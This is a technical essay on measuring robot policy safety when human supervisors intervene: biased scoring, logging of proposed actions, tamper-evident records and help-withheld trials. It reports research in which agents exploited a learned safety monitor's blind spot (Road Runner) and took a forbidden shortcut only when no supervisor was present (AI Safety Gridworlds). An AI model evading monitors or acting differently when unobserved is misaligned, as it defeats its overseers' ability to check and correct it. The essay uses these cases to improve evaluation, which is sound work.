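In the running example, dropping the 80 assisted trials makes the policy look safer than it is, even though it can seem fair to judge the policy only on the 920 trials it finished by itself. The supervisor didn't choose the 80 trials at random. Without help, 57 of them (71%) would have ended in a collision, compared with 3 of the other 920 (0.33%). Dropping them therefore leaves out 57 of the 60 collisions the policy would have had on its own.

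Statisticians call censoring informative when the reason an outcome goes unobserved is related to the outcome itself. Suppose some patients leave a medical study before the researchers know how their illness turned out. The remaining patients are still a fair sample if the others left because they moved house. But if they left because they had become too ill to travel, the remaining patients are healthier than the group that started, and the treatment looks better than it is.

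If the supervisor had stopped 80 trials at random, about 5 of them would have been dangerous. The other 920 would have contained about 55 collisions, so dropping the stopped trials would have given the correct rate of 6%. With a real supervisor, the measured rate becomes less accurate as the supervisor gets better at spotting danger. If the supervisor caught all 60 dangerous trials, no collisions would remain, and the measured collision rate would be 0% however unsafe the policy was.

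Discarding the part of each trial after the intervention and reporting accidents per unaided hour doesn't help much. The supervisor steps in just before a collision would occur, so the unaided hours include the approach to the danger but not the accident. Standard methods for incomplete records would assume that the robot would have faced only its usual risk had it continued unaided, but its risk was far higher.

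A milder form of dropping trials is to average over only the successful ones, as Hoque and colleagues do when they count interventions. They do this because failed trials tend to run until the time limit and would inflate the counts, and they report totals for all trials separately. But LazyDAgger's average of 1.73 interventions per trial with a person available covers only the 11 successes out of 20 trials, and a reader concerned with safety would want to know what happened in the other 9.

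### When the log is incomplete

The operator's log in the running example is missing 30 of the 80 interventions, so a range built from it stops at 5.3% and leaves out the true 6%. The range is also 5 points wide instead of 8, so the wrong result would look more precise to a reader.

The top of the range counts unnecessary interventions as accidents, so it stays at or above the true rate as long as missing interventions don't outnumber unnecessary ones. Here that allows for 23 missing entries, but the log is missing 30. If a skilled supervisor steps in only when a collision is coming, there are no unnecessary interventions to offset missing ones, and a single missing entry puts the true rate above the range.

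The other scoring rules don't reveal this. With 50 logged interventions, counting assisted trials as safe still gives 0.3%, and dropping them gives 3/950, or 0.32%. A team that suspects that some interventions went unlogged can raise the upper limit by one accident for each, but it needs to estimate how many are missing.

### Interventions that have nothing to do with accidents

People also intervene because a robot is making no progress, as the eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* did. To find out what prompted the takeovers in their 24 training runs, *Q-OIL* trained an expert policy for each task and used it to estimate at every moment how close the robot was to finishing.

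The robot's actions at the moments of takeover were about as good as at other times, but people took over after it had stopped getting closer to its goal or had started to slip back. On held-out data, a model based on this trend in progress identified 61% of interventions, while a model based on single bad actions identified 45%. However, people intervened at only 17.5% of the moments the better model flagged, so lack of progress explains only part of their behaviour.

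A stalled arm is often in no danger of hitting anything, so these takeovers cannot be assumed to have prevented accidents. Suppose that 70 of the 80 interventions in the running example were responses to a stalled robot and only 10 prevented a collision. The unassisted accident rate would then be 13/1,000, or 1.3%, instead of 6%, but the range would still be 0.3% to 8.3%.

We can't infer from the study what share of interventions in a real safety test is unnecessary, because its robot was simulated and couldn't hurt anyone. A person standing next to a heavy robot arm has more reason to step in out of fear. I expect the share of unnecessary interventions to vary a lot between tasks.

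Takeovers can also make matters worse. In 30% of the takeovers in *Q-OIL*, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person took control. This figure measures lost progress, not accidents. But if a clumsy takeover had caused one of the 3 collisions in the running example, the policy alone might have avoided it, and even the lower end of the range would be unreliable.

### Why a falling intervention rate is weak evidence

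Teams often present a falling intervention rate as a sign that the robot is learning. It can be one, but the rate depends on the supervisor as well as on the policy:

**intervention rate = share of trials that are dangerous and stopped + share that are harmless and stopped**

In the running example this is 5.7% + 2.3% = 8%. Suppose the policy stays the same but the supervisor comes to trust it and stops making the 23 unnecessary interventions. The rate falls by more than a quarter, to 5.7%, and the number of collisions doesn't change, so a reader who sees only the totals can't tell this from learning.

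A tired supervisor also intervenes less. Collisions should then increase, but a short test may not show it. If the supervisor catches 80% of the dangerous trials instead of 95%, the assisted accident rate rises from 0.3% to 1.2%, yet a block of 100 trials would still have about a 30% chance of containing no collisions. A supervisor who has moved to a worse viewpoint, or who now watches several robots, could miss the same trials without being tired.

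Some systems let the user set the intervention rate. In ThriftyDAgger, the user chooses roughly how often the robot should ask for help, and the software sets its thresholds to match. Hoque and colleagues set the rate to 1% of time steps in their experiments and suggest a lower setting at night, when fewer operators may be available. A robot set this way would log fewer interventions every night even if it had learned nothing. In their user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The average number of interventions per session ranged from 7.9 to 22.1, depending on the method that decided when a person took over, although all the methods started from the same demonstrations.

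Software can also replace human help. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. People controlled the arm in only 0.77% of training steps (none for towel folding), compared with 54% under an earlier method that relied on an operator for corrections. But the arm received help in 56% of steps, nearly all of it from two automatic controllers. One steered the arm back to a recorded demonstration, and the other followed a programmed plan.

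Lin and colleagues tested the policy's ability directly instead of inferring it from the low human share. At intervals during training, they switched off the automatic help for a stretch of steps and checked whether the arm made enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. They lengthened the stretch after several successful checks and shortened it after a safety stop or too large a deviation. They also tested saved versions of the policy. In a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88% over training, while its share of control time rose from 36% to 91%.

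In that task, the policy did improve as help decreased. The separate tests establish this, and without them the fall in help could have had any of the other causes. But these tests measured progress and success, so a claim that safety improved would need the same kind of test with accidents counted.

### Rules that charge for help

Some robot competitions neither ignore help nor treat it as a failure, but charge a price for it. The same idea works for accident rates. If each intervention counts as a fraction *p* of an accident, the running example gives

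**accident rate = (3 + 80 × *p*) / 1,000**

Setting *p* = 0 gives the 0.3% from counting assisted trials as safe, and *p* = 1 gives the 8.3% from counting them as accidents. To get the true 6%, *p* must be 57/80, or about 0.71, which is the share of interventions that prevented a collision. A team that doesn't know this share can't set the right penalty, and competitions choose their penalties for other reasons.

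At the DARPA finals, if a robot fell and couldn't get up, people put it back on its feet, and it had to restart the task and take a ten-minute penalty out of its one hour. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* describes how CHIMP fell halfway through a doorway on the first day and got up by itself. CHIMP finished all eight tasks in 55 minutes and 15 seconds, so the penalty would have put it over the hour.

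Help from the remote operators carried no such penalty. The humanoid's team lost only time in the two recoveries with the cinder blocks and the drill. This makes sense for a disaster robot, because its operators would be available in a real disaster and people to lift it might not be. The scores can therefore support a system claim but not a policy claim.

The rescue-robot rules of RoboCup (2026), an international robotics competition, instead give a robot extra points for crossing the course from one end zone to the other while the operator's hands stay off the controls. The robot loses the bonus for that crossing if the operator guides it at all, so a small correction loses as many points as constant steering.

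The Beijing humanoid half marathon in April 2026 ranked remote-controlled and autonomous robots together, after multiplying the remote-controlled robots' finishing times by 1.2. ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that about 40% of the teams ran autonomously, and quotes an official as saying that the rule was meant to encourage autonomous navigation.

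Multiplying remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2 changed the winner. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026) reports that a robot from the company Honor crossed the line first with an operator following in a golf cart. Enikos' *Κίνα* (2026), a Greek news report that cites Chinese state media, gives its time as 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The multiplier raises that to about 57:59, well behind an autonomous Honor robot's 50:26. Any multiplier above about 1.044 would have produced the same winner. The 1.2 is an incentive, not an estimate that remote control makes a robot 20% faster.

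The multiplier also depends only on how a team steers its robot. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) reports that the winning robot hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished the race after "adjustments by staff". It was still classed as an autonomous entrant. At the DARPA finals, a robot would have lost ten minutes if it needed people to get it going again after a fall.

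## What the log must record

Even with a complete list of interventions, the team in the running example can only place the unassisted accident rate between 0.3% and 8.3%. To narrow that range, the team needs to know what the policy was about to do each time the supervisor stepped in. The robot's software holds this information for only a fraction of a second unless someone sets it up to save the data.

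### The fields

Some entries belong to every control step (5 to 30 times a second on many robots), and others to each intervention or trial.

| Field | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The policy's output, before any filter or person changes it | It is the most direct evidence of what the robot would have done next |
| Executed action | The command that reached the motors | Accidents depend on it, and a difference from the proposed action points to help |
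| Control | Policy, safety filter, person nearby or remote person | A filter's correction and a person's can look the same |
| Start and end of each intervention | Times on the same clock as the actions | Readers can find the proposals that came just before |
| Kind and stated reason | Stop, takeover, nudge or advice, and why the person acted | Some people step in to prevent an accident and others because the robot has stalled |
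| Policy version | An identifier for the exact trained network and its settings | More training can change the behaviour overnight |
| Sensor input | The images and readings that the policy received | Others can judge the danger for themselves |
| Operator presence | Who was there, where they stood and whether they could intervene | No interventions in an empty room means more than none under a watchful supervisor |
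| Resets | Who put the robot and objects back, and how | The robot may never face the mess it makes |
| Scene changes | Anything a person moved, added or took away | A hazard may have gone before the trial began |
| Aborted and discarded trials | The trial number, the data so far, the reason and who decided | Accidents can leave the count along with the run |

Several pieces of software may process an action between the policy and the motors. Hugging Face, a company that maintains open-source AI software, describes limits on joint and gripper movement as a safety tool for robots that learn with human help. If a log records the "proposed" action after such limits or a safety filter have been applied, a reckless policy will look careful. Gadipudi and colleagues stored both the raw and the filtered action at every step. If a supervisor can also intervene, the log should also record the supervisor's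 action as a third value.

Many current policies output a short sequence of future actions. The log should keep the whole sequence, because the part that an intervention cuts off is what the robot was going to do next. Other policies give each possible action a probability and sample one. The log should include these probabilities, because a record of only the chosen actions would usually miss a dangerous action with a probability of 0.3.

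Anyone who has the policy version and the sensor input can run the policy again and check what it proposed. If the policy has a memory, they also need all the earlier sensor input from the trial.

Apart from the video, the log takes up very little storage. For a robot with 14 joints and 30 control steps a second, the proposed actions from 1,000 one-minute trials take up about 100 megabytes.

### A sample record

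Suppose the robot in the running example delivers parcels along a corridor and chooses a speed five times a second. In trial 412, a box stands in its way.

| Time (s) | Distance to box (m) | Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Policy |
| 14.2 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Policy |
| 14.4 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Policy |
| 14.6 | 0.52 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Policy |
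| 14.8 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.0 | Person nearby |
| 15.0 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.0 | Person nearby |

The rest of the record has one entry per field:

- intervention: takeover by joystick from 14.8 s to 15.0 s, which ended the trial
- stated reason: "about to hit the box"
- operator: supervisor A, two metres behind the robot, joystick in hand
- policy version: 31, the same as in trial 1
- reset and scene: supervisor A drove the robot back to the start and put the box on its planned mark
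- outcome: no collision, assisted, kept in the results

If the team records only the time, the distance and the executed speed, the log will show a robot that drove up to a box and stopped 36 centimetres away. A cautious robot would produce the same log. All 57 prevented collisions in the running example could look like this.

With the control column added, a reader could see that a person stopped the robot, but not whether the robot needed stopping. The proposed speeds help show whether it did. At 36 centimetres from the box, the policy was still proposing 0.7 metres per second, which would have brought the robot to the box in about half a second. If the intervention had been unnecessary, the policy might already have been proposing to stop. The proposed speeds don't prove that the robot needed stopping, since this policy could still have braked at 20 centimetres, but a later analysis could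 use them as evidence.

The last two proposals exist only because the policy kept running after the supervisor took over. In HACO, Li and colleagues likewise query the policy at every step and store its proposed action, even while the person is driving.

### Continuing attempts behind a clean record

A log of proposed actions can reveal danger even in a run with no accidents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of supervision on video games, including Pong, where the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. Ordinary Pong has no such rule, so the agent had no other reason to stay away.

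The experiment had three stages:

1. For about four hours, a researcher watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever it chose a move that would take the paddle into the forbidden zone, the researcher substituted a safe one, and the agent received a large penalty. The software stored each game image, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions.
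3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The agent mastered the game without a catastrophe, but it still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 100,000 frames, or once every 100 episodes.

Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent chose its actions at random from the probabilities in its policy, so it may occasionally have drawn a bad one. Alternatively, further training may have erased what it had learned. To test these explanations, they made some agents always take the most probable action, and they stopped some from learning further by setting the learning rate (the size of each policy update) to zero.

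| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not reduce the attempts, but stopping the learning did. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the main cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen gets little new data showing why it should. After this agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between 0.000000001 and 0.3.

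Results from a second group of agents suggest that the attempts would have become accidents without the Blocker. These agents also trained under a human blocker at first, but afterwards they were free to enter the forbidden zone and received only the penalty. Their catastrophe rate fell to a low level but stayed above zero.

At 0.012 attempts per episode, 1,000 episodes would contain about 12 attempts and no accidents, so an accident log would not have shown the forgetting. Penalizing blocked proposals, which is the remedy for action aliasing, did not fix the forgetting.

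Pong is a very simple world, and a robot whose policy no longer changes cannot forget in this way. But the zero in the last row comes from an agent frozen at one moment. Because the probability swings so widely, a version saved at another moment might do much worse, so the log must record the policy version for every trial.

### Judging which proposals are hazardous

The attempts in Pong are one form of the proposed-hazard rate:

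**proposed-hazard rate = trials with at least one hazardous proposal / all trials**

The log must give the unit for each rate, since the same Pong agent had a rate of 0.00001 per frame and 0.01 per episode. Accidents that didn't happen are harder to record because nobody sees them. In Pong, a catastrophe depended only on the position of the paddle, but with a real robot, a person or a model has to judge whether a proposed action is hazardous, and both make mistakes.

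The supervisor is the simplest judge, but treating every intervention as a response to a hazardous proposal gives 8.3% again in the running example, instead of the true 6%. A second person could review the proposals afterwards and try to identify the 23 unnecessary interventions.

Careful review takes a lot of time when hazards are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

**human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed**

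In the supervised stage of Pong, a person spent an average of 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw about one catastrophe per 166 observations. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes therefore took a little over four hours (0.8 seconds × 166 × 120). Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, there was only about one per 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

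A learned judge is faster but can be badly wrong about rare events. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained blockers for a small grid world in which the agent must stay out of the water. One of them learned from 1,000 steps of human decisions. It caught 96% of the actions that a person would have blocked, 70% of its blocks were correct, and it was right 78% of the time overall. These figures imply that about half the test actions were unsafe, and that it wrongly blocked about 39% of the safe ones. With the same error rates per trial, it would flag more than 400 trials in the running example instead of 60. (Another blocker, trained on 2,000 steps from a different kind of agent, made no mistakes in the test, but this was a very small world.)

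Policies can also learn to exploit a learned judge's errors. In Road Runner, another game that Saunders and colleagues used, dying on the first level could earn the agent extra points. The Blocker prevented most deaths until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. A count of hazardous proposals by that Blocker would have missed these deaths, so evaluators shouldn't rely on the model that supervised the training to count hazards.

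A third kind of judge is a formula. Gadipudi and colleagues measure how far a proposal breaks their safety filter's rule. For a robot that sets its speed directly, this comes to

**excess = proposed speed of approach − α × distance to the obstacle**

or zero if the result is negative. They prove that a robot that starts in a safe position cannot collide as long as the excess stays below α times its safety margin. The calculation is quick and the same for everyone, but it needs accurate distances and a choice of α. In the record of trial 412, with α = 1 per second, the policy first breaks the rule at 14.4 s, and by 14.8 s the excess is 0.34 metres per second. With α = 2, none of its proposals breaks the rule at all, because the limit at 36 centimetres is 0.72.

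A team should therefore publish the rule or judge along with the rate, and keep the proposals as well as the verdicts, so that someone who distrusts the judge can recompute the rate with a different one.

### Reaction delay and clocks

The takeover in the sample record begins at 14.8 s, but the proposal that caused it came earlier, because the supervisor had to notice the danger, decide and move the joystick. People needed 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong, which is a rough guide to this delay. A delay of that length would put the cause at 14.0 s, four steps earlier, or 24 steps earlier on a robot that takes 30 steps a second.

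If the policy had started to brake at 14.8 s, the log would have paired the takeover with a correct action. Li and colleagues think this happened to the car that learned to stay parked. A log should record when the takeover happened without marking any single action as its cause. It should also keep every proposal from at least the previous few seconds, so that a reviewer can look for the cause among them. A team can estimate each supervisor's delay beforehand by staging a few hazards with known start times.

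Clock errors can do more damage than slow reactions. Suppose the joystick is connected to a second computer whose clock runs 0.6 seconds ahead. The supervisor takes over and stops the robot. The robot's log records the stop at 14.8 s, but the joystick's log records the takeover at 15.4 s. Anyone who combines the two logs will conclude that the robot stopped by itself out of caution and that the supervisor then intervened for no reason.

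The simplest solution is to have one computer timestamp every entry. If that isn't possible, for instance with a remote operator, the team can start and end every trial with a signal that all the devices record, such as a button press that also flashes a light in front of the cameras. The team can then use the differences between the recorded times to align the timestamps. Numbering the entries also preserves their order when two have the same timestamp.

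### Automatic capture and operator entry

A computer should record whatever it can detect, including actions, times, who or what is in control, and the policy version. The most reliable design makes the switch that transfers control also write the log entry, so that nobody can take over and forget to log it. In the running example, such a switch would have put every takeover in the operator's log. A sensor on the motor supply can record the time of an emergency stop even if the button bypasses the software.

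Only a person can supply the reason. They should enter it right after the trial, because typing during a trial takes attention away from the robot. The log should offer a short menu of reasons and room for a comment. The menu has to include "Don't know", or people will guess.

Even attentive people make errors that matter. When the Blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of human decisions it was trained on. After they retrained it on the corrected labels, the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

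Some help, such as a push on the robot's arm or a word to a passer-by, doesn't pass through a computer. A fixed camera that films the people as well as the robot will record much of this, but someone has to watch the video. The operator can also fill in a short form after each trial, with boxes for touching the robot, moving an object and speaking to someone nearby. Each box should require a "yes" or a "no", because a blank could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody filled it in.

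### Making changes visible

A team could edit the log afterwards to improve its result, so an honest team may need to show that it didn't. A common technique is to store in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. If someone alters the entry for trial 412, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry for trial 413.

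The team could still alter the record of trial 412 and recompute every hash after it. To rule this out, the team can send the latest hash to an outsider at the end of each day. The outsider learns nothing about the trials but can later confirm that the entries made before then haven't changed.

The log should allow corrections, since the 20 minutes of relabelling in Road Runner improved the data. The team can add each correction as a new entry, with a name and a reason, and leave the original in place. It should also number the trials before running them, so that a discarded run leaves a gap that someone has to explain.

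None of this ensures that the log is accurate. If the supervisor nudged the arm and nobody wrote it down, the log will be wrong even if the hashes show that nobody has altered it.

### How existing standards compare

Cars have the most developed logging rules. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. It requires each car to carry a "data storage system for automated driving", which records when the lane-keeping system switched on or off, whether the driver overrode it by steering, accelerating or braking, and any collision it detected.

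Winfield and Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders, for robots that interact with people. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard.

Hugging Face's LeRobot software provides a widely used format for robot learning data. *LeRobot* (2026) counts more than 16,000 shared datasets in this format by September 2025. A typical one, *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), stores the robot's states, actions and time indices in tables, alongside video from two cameras. Hugging Face's guide to recording human corrections, *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, explains how a person can pause a policy, take over and hand control back.

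| Field | UN Regulation 157 | Ethical black box | LeRobot correction guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | No | No separate field | No separate field |
| Executed action | No | Optional | Yes |
| Who had control | Yes | No | No flag mentioned |
| Times of interventions | To within one second | No | Not for pauses |
| Reason | Which control the driver used | The robot's own reason, optional | No |
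| Software version | Yes | Robot version, optional | Not mentioned |
| Sensor input | No | Optional | Yes |
| Protection against changes | Required, method left open | Simple checksum | Not mentioned |

None of the three has a separate field for the proposed action. The ethical black box comes closest, with one field for the position the software demanded of a motor and another for the position the motor reached. But the demand is the command sent to the motor, so during a takeover it would be the person's command. Comparing the two fields could still reveal a hand pushing the arm. The draft's checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum.

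The car recorder and the ethical black box both overwrite their oldest data when they run out of space. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car crash recorders as little as 30 seconds. That may be enough to investigate a single accident, but calculating an accident rate requires a record of every trial.

The LeRobot procedure collects training data, so it can reasonably leave out uninteresting parts of a session. It records no frames while the robot is paused, and it lets the operator re-record an episode. In a safety test, these omissions could hide an intervention that prevented an accident or an episode with a collision. The policy also stops during a pause, so it proposes no actions to compare with the person's. To use this software for a safety test, a team would have to add the proposed action and a control flag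 to every frame, keep the policy running during pauses without letting it move the robot, and save every episode.

Regulators of driverless cars are moving towards fuller records. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE adopted a regulation for driverless cars on June 24, 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a car's recorder should store detailed motion and sensor data around triggering events such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment proposing mandatory images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it.

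Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, developed a method for British officials preparing for these rules. It uses such data to look for differences between the system's planned actions and what the car did, which is close to comparing proposed with executed actions. But if a person prevents the collision, there may be no triggering event, and the detailed data would then be missing for the cases in which help mattered.

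Rules on remote help are less consistent. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, requires the car to record both its requests to a remote operator and the operator's input. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group put remote assistance on a May 2026 list of topics that the first versions of its new rules do not address.

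## Running trials with help withheld

In trial 412, the supervisor stopped the robot in front of the box, so even a complete log can't show whether the robot would have braked on its own. Testers can find out directly by running a help-withheld trial, in which they put the robot in the same situation again and let it continue.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy, and record an identifier for the network and its settings.
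2. Write down what counts as a success and as an accident, and how many trials there will be.
3. Close every channel for human help.
4. Keep an emergency stop, and count every use of it as a failure.
5. Randomise the order of the conditions, such as trials with and without an obstacle.
6. Publish every trial, including any that ended in a technical fault.

Freezing the policy stops a team from testing many versions and reporting only the luckiest. If ten versions each collide in 6% of trials, there is a 37% chance that at least one gets through 50 trials without a collision. In their simulated tests, Ankile and colleagues decided in advance how long to train each policy and tested only the final version. The test scenes should also be new to the policy. In the last round of their nut-threading task, part of the system had trained on recordings from the test's starting positions, so the team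 scored all the policies from new starting positions. If the robot will ship with a safety filter, the filter should stay on during the trials.

Software can apply some of the criteria without anyone's judgement. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did this for a robot arm that pushes a bowl across a table. Their formula requires the hand's height to be above 0.25 whenever the contact sensor reads above 100. It also gives a margin, positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For the corridor robot, the accident criterion could be as simple as any reading from the bumper.

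The criteria should include a time limit so that the tester doesn't have to decide when a stalled robot has failed. Ankile and colleagues used limits of 40 to 57 seconds, roughly three times the length of a typical successful trial.

They count an operator's stop as a failure only if the operator records the situation as unrecoverable. That is reasonable for a success rate, but in a safety test it would let the person who stopped the robot decide whether the stop was needed. Counting every stop avoids this. The team should also report collisions and stops separately, so that readers can work out the range for the accident rate.

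Testers can keep the number of stops low by following a written rule, such as pressing the stop button only if a person or something outside the test area is in danger. If the obstacle is soft, they can let the robot hit it. A bumper that cuts the motors on contact limits the damage but still lets the collision happen and be counted.

Random order matters because robots and rooms change during the day. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) tested one policy for about 11 hours and saw its success rate drop after about 8, which the paper attributes to overheating motors. If a team ran all its trials with an obstacle in the morning and all those without one in the afternoon, it couldn't separate the effect of the obstacle from that of the heat. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods in 1,250 trials on a two-armed robot. For each starting arrangement,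 the team ran every policy in random order before moving on to the next arrangement. This spreads changes in light, wear and the operator's attention about equally across the policies.

Publishing every trial lets readers check the count and look for human help in the videos. Ankile and colleagues released a video of every test episode behind their main results, along with its outcome and the planned starting positions. They also released 400 episodes from earlier tests that the final tests replaced.

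### Closing the channels

| Channel | How to close it |
|---|---|
| Joystick or pedal | Disconnect it from the robot |
| Remote operator | Run the policy on a computer that the testers control, with no outside connection |
| Hands and voices | Keep everyone behind a barrier and film them |
| Resets | Place the objects according to a written plan, and leave before the trial starts |
| Clearing the scene | Compare the scene with a picture of the planned one |
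| Discarded runs | Number the trials in advance and account for each number |

If the supervisor keeps a joystick that is disconnected from the robot and the team logs each movement, the team can learn when the supervisor would have stepped in and how the trial ended without that help. The supervisor has to know that the joystick doesn't control the robot, or someone could rely on it in an emergency.

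Human help is hardest to withhold during resets, because somebody or something has to put the objects back. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) overlays a transparent picture of the planned scene on the live camera image so that the evaluator can line up the objects. Ankile and colleagues gave the operator a card for each trial showing where every object should go. Both methods leave the person little freedom to choose an easy position. Zhou and colleagues mostly replace the person with a second learned policy that puts the objects back.

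Even with all these channels closed, whoever wrote the plan could have chosen easy scenes. It helps if someone outside the team writes the plan, or if the software picks positions at random within limits the team has published.

### Keeping the trials safe

If a robot collides in 6% of its trials, testers who withhold help will have to allow about three collisions in every 50. They need to make those collisions harmless before the trials start.

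Simulation is a sensible first stage, since a policy that often collides there probably isn't ready for a real corridor, but it can't replace real trials. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulated and real tests of six general-purpose policies, one policy did very badly in simulation at moving a toy eggplant into a sink but had a high success rate on the real robot. The opposite error, in which a policy does well in simulation but fails on the real robot, would be dangerous. A clean record in simulation is therefore a reason to go on to the next stage, but it can't support a claim about the real robot.

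The next stage can be a short series of real trials with help still available. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of universities that test each other's policies on the same type of robot arm. Before a new policy goes out to the network, a specially trained evaluator runs it in a few scenes, ready to intervene quickly, a role the paper compares to that of a test driver in an autonomous car. Because these trials are assisted, the team should report them separately from the unassisted accident rate.

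Help-withheld trials can then begin at low speed. Collision energy rises with the square of the speed, so slowing the corridor robot from 0.8 to 0.2 metres per second reduces that energy by a factor of 16. But low speed also makes the task easier. The policy sets the speed five times a second, so the robot covers 16 centimetres between decisions at 0.8 metres per second and only 4 at 0.2, which gives it four times as many chances to correct a mistake on the way to the box. A claim about normal use therefore needs trials at normal speed as well.

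Soft or dummy obstacles make those trials safer, such as a foam box in place of a wooden one or a dummy on a sled in place of a pedestrian. The substitutes have to look like the real obstacles to the robot's sensors, or the test won't show how the policy responds to real ones. Testers can check this without moving the robot by giving the policy recorded images of the real obstacle and its substitute and comparing the actions it outputs.

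Barriers should protect people and equipment outside the test area without keeping the robot away from the hazard. Zhou and colleagues confine their robot arm to a safe region so that poor policies don't damage the robot or the scene. This makes sense when measuring success rates, but a safety test would need either a region large enough for the accident to happen or a log of when the policy tried to leave the region.

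The team should also decide beforehand how many collisions will end the test. With a limit of three, a robot that collides in 6% of trials would reach the limit after 50 trials on average. Stopping there is acceptable if the team made the rule public from the start and reports that it ended the test.

### Testing caution directly

A low unassisted accident rate can also come from slowness or easy scenes, so testers need to test for caution separately. They can place hazards at graded distances from the robot's route and run matched trials without the hazards.

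For the corridor robot, a foam box could stand on the route or 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 metres to one side. Each of these trials has a matched trial with the same start, parcel and lighting but no box.

| Robot | Box on the route | Box 0.3 m to the side | Box 1.2 m to the side | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Stops or goes around it, then delivers | Slows or moves over, then delivers | Delivers at normal speed | Delivers at normal speed |
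| Slow everywhere | May avoid it | Delivers slowly | Delivers slowly | Delivers slowly |
| Frozen | No collision and no delivery | No delivery | No delivery | No delivery |
| Reckless | Collides | Delivers at normal speed | Delivers at normal speed | Delivers at normal speed |

A simple measure of caution at each distance is

**slowdown = speed in the matched trial without the box − speed in the trial with the box**

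where both speeds are the policy's proposals at the same point in the corridor. For a cautious robot, the slowdown might be 0.6 metres per second with the box on the route, 0.3 with the box just beside it, and zero with the box 1.2 metres away. A frozen robot has a slowdown of zero everywhere, because it doesn't move in the matched trials either. The same goes for a robot that is equally slow everywhere. A robot that keeps its speed but steers around the box also has no slowdown, so the testers should measure the change in its path too.

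Without the matched trials, a safety rule can favour a robot that does nothing. In the bowl-pushing task that Kress-Gazit and colleagues used, the trials in which the arm never touched the bowl satisfied the rule by the widest margin, about 80. Trials with contact had margins around zero, though the difference partly reflects the scale of the contact sensor. By this measure, the policy that most often failed to touch the bowl looked the safest.

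The dummy's distance along the route also matters, because some collisions are unavoidable. If a robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 0.32 metres to stop (0.8² / 2). It may travel another 0.16 metres before the policy's next decision. At full speed, it might therefore hit a dummy that slides out less than 0.48 metres ahead, whatever the policy proposes next. Trials within that distance instead test whether the robot had already slowed down at a corner where someone might step out.

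The hazards should also cover the corridor evenly. Failures can cluster in a small share of starting positions, so the few positions testers pick may miss them. Random choice also leaves gaps and clumps. Ankile and colleagues used a scrambled Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a space more evenly than random ones. Testers could place the boxes along the corridor the same way.

### Trials with and without a visible supervisor

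Closing the help channels leaves the supervisor in the robot's view. If the policy has learned to behave differently when a supervisor is visible, the test won't predict what the robot does alone.

In 2017, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a small simulated test of this problem, the "absent supervisor" environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and the shortest path runs through a forbidden square. At the start of each episode, the software randomly decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can observe the result. The agent loses points for entering the forbidden square only if the supervisor is there. The designers wanted the agent to avoid the square in both cases, and they measured this separately from the reward. The standard learning algorithms they tested learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

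This result does not require an intention to deceive. The shortcut carried no penalty in half of the episodes, and the agent learned this through ordinary reward learning. However, the environment was tiny, and the agent's input plainly showed when the supervisor was present. The result shows how the difference can arise, but not how often it does in real robots.

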